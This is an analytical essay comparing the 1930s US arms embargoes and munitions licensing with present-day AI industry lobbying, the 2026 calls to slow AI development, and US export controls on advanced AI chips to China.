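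The government charged the Curtiss-Wright Export Corporation, which sold aircraft and weapons abroad, with conspiring to sell fifteen machine guns to Bolivia in breach of the ban under the Chaco resolution. The company argued that Congress had unconstitutionally given its power to the president by letting him decide whether to impose the ban. On 21 December 1936 the Supreme Court rejected that argument in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* Justice George Sutherland's opinion held that Congress could give the president much more discretion in foreign affairs than in domestic ones.

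So the Constitution allowed the kind of law Stimson and Hull had wanted, but in 1935 Congress chose to give the president less discretion over a general embargo than it had given him over the Chaco embargo.

### Italy and the oil gap

Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in October 1935 was the first test of the general embargo. Roosevelt applied it to both countries on 5 October, almost two months before the licensing system took effect. According to the museum's account, the embargo cut off American arms sales to Italy.

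That success did Italy little harm, because it had its own arms industry. It needed oil and other materials from abroad, but the law did not cover those. Finch notes that Congress had declined to let the president restrict raw materials essential to war. Roosevelt tried persuasion instead, saying on 30 October that he did not believe Americans would want "abnormally increased profits" from trade that prolonged the fighting. Hull also appealed to exporters.

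The gap in American law also helped dissuade League members from cutting off Italy's oil. The Spectator (1939) recalled that they rejected the idea largely because they expected American companies to go on selling, and did not believe assurances that moral pressure would be enough to restrain those companies. By 1939, after American aircraft makers had given up most of their Japanese business under such pressure, The Spectator thought the sceptics had probably been wrong.

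The comparison between aircraft and oil is weak. Military aircraft came from a small group of firms that had registered with the State Department, needed a licence for every export and hoped for orders from the American armed forces. Oil exporters did not have to register or get licences, so an official trying to persuade them had no list of firms to write to, as he did for aircraft manufacturers.

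### The Vimalert licence

The embargo applied only to wars between states, so it did not cover the Spanish Civil War, which began in July 1936. The licensing rules also obliged the State Department to approve arms exports to Spain if a registered firm insisted.

For several months, the department told would-be exporters that the government wanted to keep out of the conflict, and they all withdrew. Joseph Green, the head of the department's Office of Arms and Munitions Control, had no legal power to refuse applicants, but Time's *The Cabinet Vimalert Affair* describes how he wheedled or scared each one into giving up.

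Robert Cuse of Jersey City called his bluff by seeking to send $2,777,000 worth of equipment to the Spanish government. Cuse's company, Vimalert, had dealt in second-hand aircraft and parts for about fifteen years and had made some sales to the Soviet Union. The cargo included 18 sporting and commercial aircraft, 411 engines and enough parts to build 150 more. The engines and parts were surplus that the US Army had sold as unfit for service. Rival dealers estimated that Cuse had paid junk prices and would make between $1.5 million and $2 million.

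The department granted the licences on 28 December, a week after the *Curtiss-Wright* judgment, and then telegraphed its embassies in the main European capitals to explain the decision. Finch, who reprints the telegram, thought it was new for the United States to apologise to other governments for an export of war materials. The department regretted Cuse's "unfortunate non-compliance" but conceded that it could not deny him his right to a licence. Cuse said he had bought commercial aircraft for a country with which the United States was not at war, and had complied with the law.

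A second exporter soon obtained licences for $4.5 million in war supplies, bringing the total for the two consignments to almost $7.3 million. Congress responded with a law that applied only to Spain. It banned arms exports to either side and cancelled existing licences for future shipments. Roosevelt signed it on 8 January 1937, less than two weeks after Cuse had received his licences.

Green's informal persuasion had restrained several dealers without a statute, but one determined dealer, Cuse, was enough to defeat it. Once Cuse had his licences, competitors knew that they could get them too.

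Even the new law was hard to enforce. In November 1936 Miles Sherover, acting for the Spanish government, had ordered twenty aircraft from the Bellanca company and paid with money from the Spanish embassy. Bellanca had not built any of them when the ban took effect. The U.S. State Department telegraphed Paris that Sherover now claimed to have sold the aircraft to Air France, and that they were to be shipped from New York to Le Havre. His sales company had registered as an arms exporter in March, but registration did not check whether the buyer he named was the real one. Mexico was another route, and its president announced that his country had sent Spain's government $1,465,658 worth of war material.

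Permits for individual shipments could not control designs that companies had already sold, so American designs could also reach a war without any American aircraft leaving the country. According to repeated reports from Spain, the government's air force had Curtiss, Martin and Boeing aircraft. The U.S. State Department found no concrete evidence that anyone in Spain was flying aircraft those companies had built in the United States, but it understood that all three had licensed the Soviet government to manufacture their models.

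### How Congress changed the law

Congress revised the embargo repeatedly while leaving the licensing system almost alone.

| Law | Arms embargo | Money and other goods | Registration and licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1935 | Wars between states, until February 1936 | No restriction | Permanent system |
| February 1936 | Extended to May 1937 | Ban on loans to countries at war | Kept |
| January 1937 | Spain added by a separate law | No change | Existing licences for Spain cancelled |
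| May 1937 | No end date; serious civil wars added | Loan ban kept; cash-and-carry until May 1939 | Lower fee for small firms |
| November 1939 | Repealed | Loan ban kept; cash-and-carry for arms and other goods | Kept |

In 1936, Congress mainly targeted lending and banned new loans to countries at war. Many Americans believed that loans to Britain and France had helped draw the United States into the First World War. Roosevelt had hoped for a more flexible law, but Congress passed a stricter one.

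The U.S. Congress' *Neutrality Act of 1937* (1937) closed the gap that Cuse had used, but only if the president found that a civil war was serious enough for arms exports to endanger the peace of the United States. If he did, or if he proclaimed a war between states, every licence for the countries concerned became void at once.

The 1937 Act also introduced cash-and-carry, which the financier Bernard Baruch had proposed. Countries at war still could not buy arms. For other goods, the president could require the buyer to take full ownership before the cargo left port, and could forbid American ships to carry goods he listed. The exporter had to swear that no American still had any interest in the cargo, so no American owner would demand that the government retaliate if a submarine sank it.

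These rules addressed the risk that trade would draw the United States into the war, but did little to stop trade from sustaining it. They also favoured countries with money and ships, which included Japan as well as Britain and France, according to the museum's account.

Congress expressly kept raw materials off the arms list. The 1937 Act limited the list to goods of the kind named in Roosevelt's April 1936 proclamation and in the 1925 Geneva treaty. That treaty never came into force, but its list remained part of the American legal definition of a weapon.

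The changes to registration were minor. The fee fell from $500 to $100 for firms with arms sales below $50,000 a year, and the Treasury refunded $400 to those that had already paid the full amount. The original fee might have mattered to a small dealer, but it would have been negligible for Du Pont.

In March 1939 Congress refused to lift the embargo. Germany invaded Poland in September, and Roosevelt told Congress that he regretted signing the original Act. In November Congress repealed the embargo, so that Britain and France could buy American arms if they paid in cash and transported them themselves. The registration and licensing system remained.

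### The case for and against an impartial embargo

Critics argued that a ban on sales to both sides helps the side that is already better armed. If one country makes nearly all its own weapons and the other has to import them, the ban barely affects the first army and may cripple the second. Ethiopia was in the weaker position against Italy. An aggressor can also stock up beforehand, since it chooses when the war begins.

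In Spain the ban applied equally to the government and the rebels, but a government could normally expect to buy arms abroad. Germany and Italy were helping the rebels, and the Soviet Union was helping the government. Finch, writing as the American ban took effect, observed that men and supplies were still pouring in to both sides despite a European agreement not to intervene. The American embargo only removed one supplier, so it could not make the contest even.

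Roosevelt chose not to apply the embargo to the war between Japan and China, the largest of its time. Full-scale fighting began in July 1937. By then the law required a ban only after the president had found that a state of war existed, and Roosevelt never made that finding. China, the weaker industrial power, could therefore keep buying American arms, but so could Japan.

Defenders of the embargo, including Senators Gerald Nye, William Borah and Hiram Johnson, cared more about keeping the United States out of war than about the law's effect on the balance between foreign armies. They thought that a president who could ban arms to one side could commit the country to the other. The embargoed side might then retaliate, and the choice to go to war would already have been made before Congress voted on it.

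Green had answered this in May 1933, when he presented the State Department's case for a discretionary embargo to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In a statement in the ibiblio archive, he argued that a president who wanted to stir up a conflict already had simpler and quicker ways. That was true but unlikely to reassure senators who wanted to reduce the president's options.

Another advantage of an automatic ban is that it leaves private firms much less to lobby for. If the president can decide which side to arm, every company with an order at stake has a reason to lobby him and to spread alarming stories about its customer's enemy. An automatic ban would also have prevented a firm from supplying both armies, as British companies did in the conflict over Manchuria.

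The critics made the stronger case about how the embargo affected wars, but both sides were debating what to do after a war had begun. The arms makers that the Nye Committee investigated did much of their damage before war began, by selling warships to rival countries or exaggerating one country's plans to another. The embargo did not apply then, and the licensing rules required officials to approve the sales.

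### The 1938 request to aircraft makers

In 1938 the State Department found a way to restrain sales to one side in a war without a new law. American companies were selling military aircraft to Japan, whose air force was bombing Chinese cities. The Wairarapa Times-Age's *Bombing Planes* (1938) reported that Japan bought nearly $2 million of American aircraft and engines in April alone. That June, Hull telegraphed the American ambassador in Tokyo that purchases were rising steadily. The department had licensed fourteen aircraft for Japan on 9 June, and Japanese buyers had approached an American company about an exceptionally large number of bombers.

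When a reporter asked on 11 June about plans to discourage sales of American bombing planes, Hull spoke out against the bombing of civilians (U.S. State Department, *Memorandum of a Press Conference of the Secretary of State*, 1938). He did not name Japan, but he clearly meant it, because sales to Spain were already illegal and China had not bombed civilians.

Some companies were apparently unsure what the government wanted, so on 1 July Green (1938) wrote to 148 people and companies. He told them that the government strongly opposed selling aircraft or aeronautical equipment to countries that bombed civilians, and that the department would issue licences for such exports only "with great regret". He added that firms that could not get out of an existing contract might wish to tell the department its terms before shipping anything.

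The wording reflected the limits of the 1935 law, under which Green could express regret about a licence but could not refuse it. The law did give him the addresses of everyone who had registered as a maker or exporter of aircraft or aeronautical equipment. He was writing to all of them, and each would have to apply to his office again for the next licence.

Hull's request largely worked. In January 1939 the Otago Daily Times' *American Munitions* (1939) reported the Munitions Control Board's announcement that Japan had imported $9 million worth of American aircraft in the first half of 1938, and that all but one company had complied with the request since then. The newspaper wrongly called the policy a ban. The Spectator pointed out that exports to Japan were still legal, and that a manufacturer might even face legal action for breaking its contract, but it understood that practically no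 aircraft had gone to Japan in six months.

Japan also treated the request as effective. According to a reply by the U.S. State Department, Japan later protested that the measures had much the same effect as an embargo and violated a 1911 commercial treaty. Japan may have overstated the effect to support its legal case, but its complaint fits the board's account.

Several conditions helped Green succeed where he had failed with Cuse. Most Americans who followed the war disliked the bombing, as did the president and the State Department. Established aircraft manufacturers had reputations to protect and hoped for American military orders, while Cuse dealt in second-hand parts and could earn a fortune from one sale. The evidence is not enough to tell how much each condition mattered. Some firms may also have given up Japanese orders because they expected better ones at home.

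In 1939 the government extended the policy to materials essential for making aircraft, and to plans, plants and technical information, according to an official U.S. government history. This covered some of the know-how that the original request had left out. On 2 December, Roosevelt's *Statement Discouraging the Sale of Airplanes to Belligerents Who Bomb Civilians* (1939) asked companies to bear the bombing in mind before negotiating contracts with the countries responsible. Officials were also preparing to apply the policy to the Soviet Union. In a U.S. State Department memorandum on the plan, Colonel Johnson, a senior official in the War Department, which itself placed orders with these companies, reported that he had already tried informally to dissuade manufacturers from signing Soviet contracts.

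This was the discretionary embargo that Congress had refused to write into law. Officials chose which countries to target by judging those countries' conduct. Because the arrangement was informal, a company that complied could lose money to a competitor that refused, and no court or legislature had approved the choice of target.

### What the published licences revealed

The board's first annual report (National Munitions Control Board, 1937) covered the year to November 1936, ran to 82 pages and was sold to the public for fifteen cents. Green's office also published monthly summaries of its licences, so readers could learn within weeks, instead of years, which countries were buying American arms.

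Diplomats paid attention to the published licence figures. In *Memorandum of Conversation*, Green says he called in the Chinese ambassador because one month's licences disturbed him. They totalled $893,983 for Japan, about five times the $176,044 for China. Green explained to the ambassador why the department published such numbers.

In *Memorandum*, Charles Yost, Green's deputy, records a visit by a Chinese diplomat who repeated his government's concern about the figures. Yost showed him the draft release for June, in which China ranked second among the buyers. He added that the department was thinking of publishing every three months, and that this would very likely be the last monthly release. China, which had ratified the 1925 convention unconditionally, was making the same complaint that importers had made at Geneva.

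Britain disclosed less about its arms licences than the United States did. In June 1938 a member of Parliament asked about licences for Japan. Oliver Stanley, the President of the Board of Trade, replied that the government had issued ten in the past year, and he gave the total value of the arms Britain had shipped there. But he said it was against the public interest to publish the particulars of licences for individual destinations (Hansard (1938)).

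The American figures had gaps too. They counted export licences, and a firm might ship the goods months later or never. They recorded the stated destination, which in a case like Sherover's might not be the final one. They left out everything that was not a weapon. *America's Share in Japan's War Guilt* (1938), by the American Committee for Non-Participation in Japanese Aggression, claimed that Japan relied on the United States for half of its war supplies, including iron, steel, oil and copper. That was a campaigners' estimate, but even a much smaller share would have far exceeded what the licences showed. The figures also did not show how firms had won their sales.

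There is little sign that publication alone changed what any company did. Aircraft sales to Japan grew during the spring of 1938, when the figures were already public. Sales collapsed only after Hull had condemned the trade and Green had written to every registered firm. Officials could use the figures to see the problem and later to announce who was cooperating. But firms responded to a specific request from a government whose goodwill they needed, and publicity gave that request more force.

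### What survived

The licensing half of the 1935 law outlasted the embargo and became the model for American arms export control. Its main successor is the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Companies that make weapons on the US Munitions List must still register with the State Department, even if they never export. Exporters must also register and get the department's permission to send those weapons abroad. The Commerce Department separately licenses goods with both civilian and military uses, including advanced AI chips. *Information on shipments to be given Chairman of National Munitions Control Board*, a provision still in the U.S. Code, requires the Army and Navy to report certain arms exports to the old board's chairman for inclusion in its annual report.

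The biggest change is that the State Department can now refuse a licence on grounds of national security or foreign policy. Cuse could demand one because he had registered and no law forbade the sale. The 1976 Act, as amended, also directs officials to consider whether an export would contribute to an arms race or make a conflict more likely to break out or escalate. Under the 1935 law, Green could not have withheld a licence for either reason.

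## How might AI developers push states towards escalation?

American officials can now refuse an arms export that might feed an arms race. But AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, press governments less through exports than through advice to officials, political spending and the movement of people between the industry and government. No inquiry has published their private correspondence on the scale that the Nye Committee published that of arms makers, so the evidence comes mainly from public letters, spending reports and career moves.

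### Fear of a rival

In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for ideas for a national AI Action Plan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among those that replied, according to Just Security. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice-president for global affairs, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to become the global leader in AI by 2030, and that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing".

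His main evidence was R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had recently released. He conceded that R1 at best matched several American models, and said it mattered as a gauge of the competition, not for its capabilities.

Lehane used the rivalry to support a long list of requests, nearly all of which would have helped OpenAI even if China had no AI industry. He wrote that if Chinese developers could train on any data while American companies lost fair use of copyrighted works, "the race for AI is effectively over". He counted 781 AI bills in the American states that year and argued that such laws would burden American companies more than Chinese ones. He wanted Congress to exempt companies that joined a voluntary federal scheme from state rules on the security of the most advanced models. He also asked for tax credits, loans and government purchase guarantees to help build data centres.

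A company can push a state towards escalation without lying. OpenAI was plainly asking the state to compete harder, even though Chinese competition in AI was real. Unlike the Bath Iron Works, it made its case openly and under its own name.

It is much harder to show that the letter changed policy. President Trump's January 2025 order had already made American "global dominance" in AI official policy, and Lehane quoted that order at the top of his letter. In October, OpenAI (2025) told the same office it was pleased that the finished plan recognised how far America's lead depended on chips, data, talent and energy. The government may have taken the company's advice or reached the same view on its own.

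Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar argument in February 2025. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, he cited the threat of authoritarian governments gaining military dominance through AI as a reason to accelerate American leadership. *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion article published in Responsible Statecraft before the 2024 election, describes a cruder campaign by the American Edge Project, a group through which Meta had spent more than $85 million. Its advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The article also cites the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who said that once he mentioned China, policymakers in Washington stopped favouring regulation and started talking about beating the Chinese.

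The AI Now Institute traces this use of the "AI arms race" to the mid-2010s. It argues that people with industry motives have been the main people invoking it since then, and that they used it to resist regulation, including a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill. More recently, it says, the same argument has been used to justify subsidies, direct investment and export controls.

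That history shows how companies used the phrase, but not that officials learned it from them. By 2021 a government body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, was warning that the United States would probably lose its lead to China within a decade unless it acted. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, so the warning is hard to attribute to government or industry alone.

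### Selling to both sides

Vickers and Electric Boat sold arms to rival states in South America, whereas OpenAI took almost the opposite position on sales to China. OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked the US government to sort countries into three tiers and to bar the lowest, China and a few countries aligned with it, from American AI systems. Anthropic's Dario Amodei later backed tighter limits on chip exports. In this respect, chip makers that want to sell to China resemble the arms firms more than AI developers do.

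Meta is a partial exception. It published the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computing power could run them, in China as well as in America. In November 2024 it also offered Llama to the US government for national security work. Both rivals could therefore use the same product, although Meta had no need to frighten one into buying by telling it what the other had ordered.

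Competition for customers elsewhere may matter more. Lehane wanted Washington to help as many countries as possible build on American AI and to coordinate global bans on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. If one state helps its companies win foreign customers, its rival has a reason to do the same. A supplier can also gain from many governments' fear of falling behind without selling to an enemy. According to the AI Now Institute, the chip maker Nvidia promotes "sovereign AI", the idea that each country should be able to produce its own. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion plan for large AI computing centres, and France announced about €110 billion in investment pledges.

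### Obstructing agreements

William Shearer lobbied against a naval treaty for American shipyards. AI developers have lobbied mostly over domestic law, although Lehane also asked Washington to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their rules on American AI firms. Domestic law still matters to the rivalry between states, because a government can hardly promise another state a slowdown it lacks the power to impose on its own companies.

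Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. Together with Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, they had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026).

The two specialist developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, started from a low base. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter and OpenAI $1 million, a record for each. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), citing the Financial Times, put their totals at $3.53 million and $2.22 million by the end of June. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones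 en lobby en Washington* (2026) reported another $2.11 million and $1.53 million for the third quarter, bringing the nine-month totals to about $5.6 million for Anthropic and $3.8 million for OpenAI.

Lobbying filings list the subjects a company raised but not what it asked for, so these sums do not measure opposition to regulation. Anthropic's filing covered export controls, children's online safety and a bill on who should pay for data centres' electricity. OpenAI lobbied on copyright, security tests for advanced models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the Financial Times that the industry was lobbying as much for government support as against regulation.

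Two rival political networks spent far more on the midterm elections of November 2026, using super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums. Leading the Future, which favours light federal regulation, received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, according to Koltai (2026), *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Public First, which has money from Amodei, wants stricter rules. The results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which took Public First's spending from the group's own figures.

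| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

Leading the Future's success rate is less impressive than it looks, because many of the candidates it backed were in safe seats. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI groups had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

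Their largest fight was over a Democratic congressional primary in New York, which Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI law, lost. Public First supported him and Leading the Future opposed him. Sledge put the two networks' spending on the race at $21.3 million, more than twice what Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on federal lobbying in nine months.

The advertisements often did not mention AI, let alone China. Koltai found that Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups also adjusted their message on Trump to suit different voters. So the networks were mostly buying goodwill among politicians rather than spreading fear of a rival among voters.

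Campaign spending did not always secure a politician's support. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then backed state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. But a group that wants to stop a law needs fewer allies than one that wants to pass it. A bill must get through both houses of Congress and avoid a veto, so its opponents need to block it at only one of those stages.

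Neither network is simply an arm of a company. The AI firms stress their independence from the groups, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), although OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive Leading the Future. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped plans to give the group another $25 million.

Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that does not have to name its donors, on the condition that the money not go towards elections. Public First Action gave $24.3 million to three super PACs. The restriction matters, but a gift for one purpose can free other money for campaigning, and outsiders cannot see enough of the accounts to tell whether this one did.

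The biggest spender was Elon Musk, who put more than $445 million into the election. He controls the AI developer xAI, but he has so many other interests in Washington that it would be misleading to count this as spending on AI policy.

### Influence inside departments

Several people from the technology industry took senior posts in the Trump administration. Michael Kratsios came from Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, to head the office that had asked for ideas for the Action Plan. David Sacks, a technology investor, became the White House's "AI czar". Trump nominated Jacob Helberg of Palantir, a software company with a large military business, for a senior State Department post. Helberg had co-founded the Hill & Valley Forum, where technology executives meet legislators to discuss countering Chinese influence on the industry. None of the three came directly from OpenAI,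 Anthropic or Google, so their appointments are better evidence of the wider industry's access than of the developers' own.

The developers have also become military suppliers. OpenAI removed its ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google dropped its ban on using its AI for weapons in February 2025. By July 2025 the US Defense Department had announced contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million.

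Lehane wanted a closer relationship with the government. He asked it to pay for custom models, trained on classified data, for national security tasks that had no commercial market, and to speed up the security clearances that AI companies need for such work. Officials who came to rely on such a model would have a reason to protect the company that made it, much as the War Department protected du Pont.

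However, supplying the government has not protected the companies from government intervention. In June 2026 the government moved to halt the launch of Anthropic's Fable model because of cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS.

### The calls to slow down

Events in the second half of 2026 complicate the case that AI developers push states towards escalation. In July, AI companies endorsed a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with him. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement among the major labs, but thought other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

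Governments were among those forces. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that experts doubted Trump and the Chinese president Xi Jinping would agree to a slowdown when they met that month. Both leaders seemed uninterested in the idea or even hostile to it. After the meeting, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". A few days later he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits.

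On 30 November Amodei went further and asked Congress to give the government power to halt the development of dangerous models. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Hours later Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Earlier in the same election cycle, Brockman had given $25 million to a group that opposed strict regulation.

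Anthropic also postponed its own pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from expanding its models' capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some of the lost time.

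The delay is better evidence than the essays because delaying could put Anthropic behind its competitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. He was comparing Anthropic with other American developers, not with China. On that account, much of the speed comes from competition among American companies, which an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not end by itself.

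Other evidence of the companies' conduct is mixed. On 5 November ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. Later that month OpenAI published figures on how well its successive models had learned to predict text. Thezvi's *AI #196* noted that OpenAI asked other developers to do the same and proposed using the measure to track the pace of development. Such figures would help outsiders check whether any developer was slowing down, but publishing them did not slow OpenAI.

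In November, Amodei proposed slower AI development at home and backed three bills to tighten export restrictions on AI chips and other advanced technology. Holding a rival back may give the leading country time to be careful, but it may also convince the rival that it must build its own chips as fast as it can.

### Who drives the competition?

Critics of the industry argue that companies drive the rivalry between states because they profit from it. In the AI Now Institute's account, the arms race brings companies government support, shields them from regulation and makes them too strategically important for the state to let fail. Responsible Statecraft adds that companies, rather than governments, make most of the breakthroughs in AI, unlike in the nuclear arms race. On this view, states don't set the pace of the technology they are competing over.

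The opposite view is that states drive the competition and companies follow. The AI Now Institute acknowledges that the Biden administration restricted chip exports to China and planned wide government use of AI before Trump took office. This case grew stronger in autumn 2026, when two leading developers asked for a slower pace and the president refused.

But that refusal was not wholly independent of the industry. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million in the 2026 election cycle and the Brockmans gave $50 million, both mostly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Trump had also heard years of warnings from the industry about losing to China, and companies that help to start a race may be unable to stop it later.

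A more suspicious interpretation is that the appeals for safety also serve the companies. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers and safety organisations have used both the supposed arms race and speculative existential risks to replace established safety standards with weaker ones, speeding up military adoption of AI. Both work at the AI Now Institute, so their paper does not independently support the institute's account of the arms race. They also wrote before the 2026 calls, which asked for outside audits and government power to stop a model, not weaker standards.

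Self-interest could still explain some of those calls. Large companies can afford compliance costs that might bankrupt a small competitor, and a pause that binds everyone preserves the leaders' advantage. Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days before Amodei's November essay. The shares rose more than 10 per cent on the day he announced the delay, but they had fallen the week before, and we can't infer from one day's price why investors bought. A proposal that benefits the company making it can still reduce escalatory pressure, provided that governments and rival companies would slow down if they adopted it.

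Better evidence could show whether companies or states drive the competition. If companies do, their arguments and requests should appear in drafts of official plans soon after they submit them, and officials should ease off when the companies change their minds. If states do, policy should stay much the same whatever the companies ask for. Trump's response in September fits the second prediction, but a few months is a short test, and the developers were still building more capable models while they asked for restraint.

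It is easier to test whether the safety appeals are sincere. Records of what Anthropic and OpenAI ask for when Congress drafts binding rules, including rules that would hurt them more than their competitors, would be far better evidence than their essays. Private messages from early 2025, like the letters the Nye Committee obtained, would also show whether executives believed their warnings about China. After the Democrats' victory in November 2026, Senator Ed Markey said technology executives should expect a great many subpoenas.

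## Can export licences and embargoes restrain AI developers?

The United States requires licences to export the chips that AI developers depend on, but not the models they build with them. Licensing therefore restrains chip makers, above all Nvidia, much more than it restrains OpenAI or Anthropic.

### How the chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps the list of controlled goods and issues the licences. The list covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. BIS grades chips largely by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. Nvidia's H200, a chip for training and running AI models, has a TPP of about 16,000.

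BIS can refuse export licences, unlike the officials who had to give Robert Cuse his in 1936. Its default is to refuse licences to export the most advanced chips to China unless the applicant can justify an exception. Since October 2022 it has widened these controls in stages to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power they need for frontier AI, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the latest change, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

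BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have sorted countries into tiers, set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and added controls on some model weights. Chip companies, data-centre companies and American allies objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

President Trump then negotiated over individual chips. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, for the Chinese market. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence to export the H20, and in August it agreed to issue licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. On 8 December Trump offered a similar bargain, with a 25 per cent fee, for the much more powerful H200 and a rival chip from AMD, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra.

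The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the offer into effect on 15 January 2026. BIS would now judge applications for these chips case by case, on several conditions:

- The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers.
- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
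- The buyer must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory must test a sample in the United States before each shipment leaves.

In November 2026 BIS tightened the controls again. A new rule extended licensing to chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also required licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government saw a high risk of diversion. The same rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule.

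The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences, but the White House made the main decisions. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed its release. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took that wording as a sign that agencies had disagreed about issuing the rule.

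China's government also influenced whether licensed chips reached the country. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), BIS granted those approvals between December 2025 and May 2026, but none of the H200s had arrived by May, and in July an official told the committee that very few had shipped.

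Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping all licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H20 and the H200, but did not explain why. Washington had already allowed the H200 sales, but about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

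### Nvidia's lobbying

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, spent years asking for access to China. He argued that American sales would make Chinese companies dependent on American technology, while a ban would force Chinese chip makers to improve. He also had a commercial interest in those sales. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), he complained in 2025 that a $50 billion Chinese market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry".

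In December 2025 Huang met Trump, and a bill that would have given American buyers priority for chips was dropped from that year's defence legislation. Approval of H200 sales followed soon after. An opinion article, The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, treats these events as connected. The sequence suggests influence but does not prove it, and Huang did not get everything he wanted. Nvidia also asked to sell its newer Blackwell chips to China, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

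Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, gave more direct evidence of how officials wrote the licence conditions when he answered questions from members of Congress on 2 December 2026. According to the House committee's summary, the Commerce Department had shown Nvidia its draft conditions early that year, and Nvidia then asked two of the Chinese buyers, Alibaba and ByteDance, for comments. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, asked Teter to join a call with American agencies and summarise what the Chinese companies wanted. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the department accepted any of their changes.

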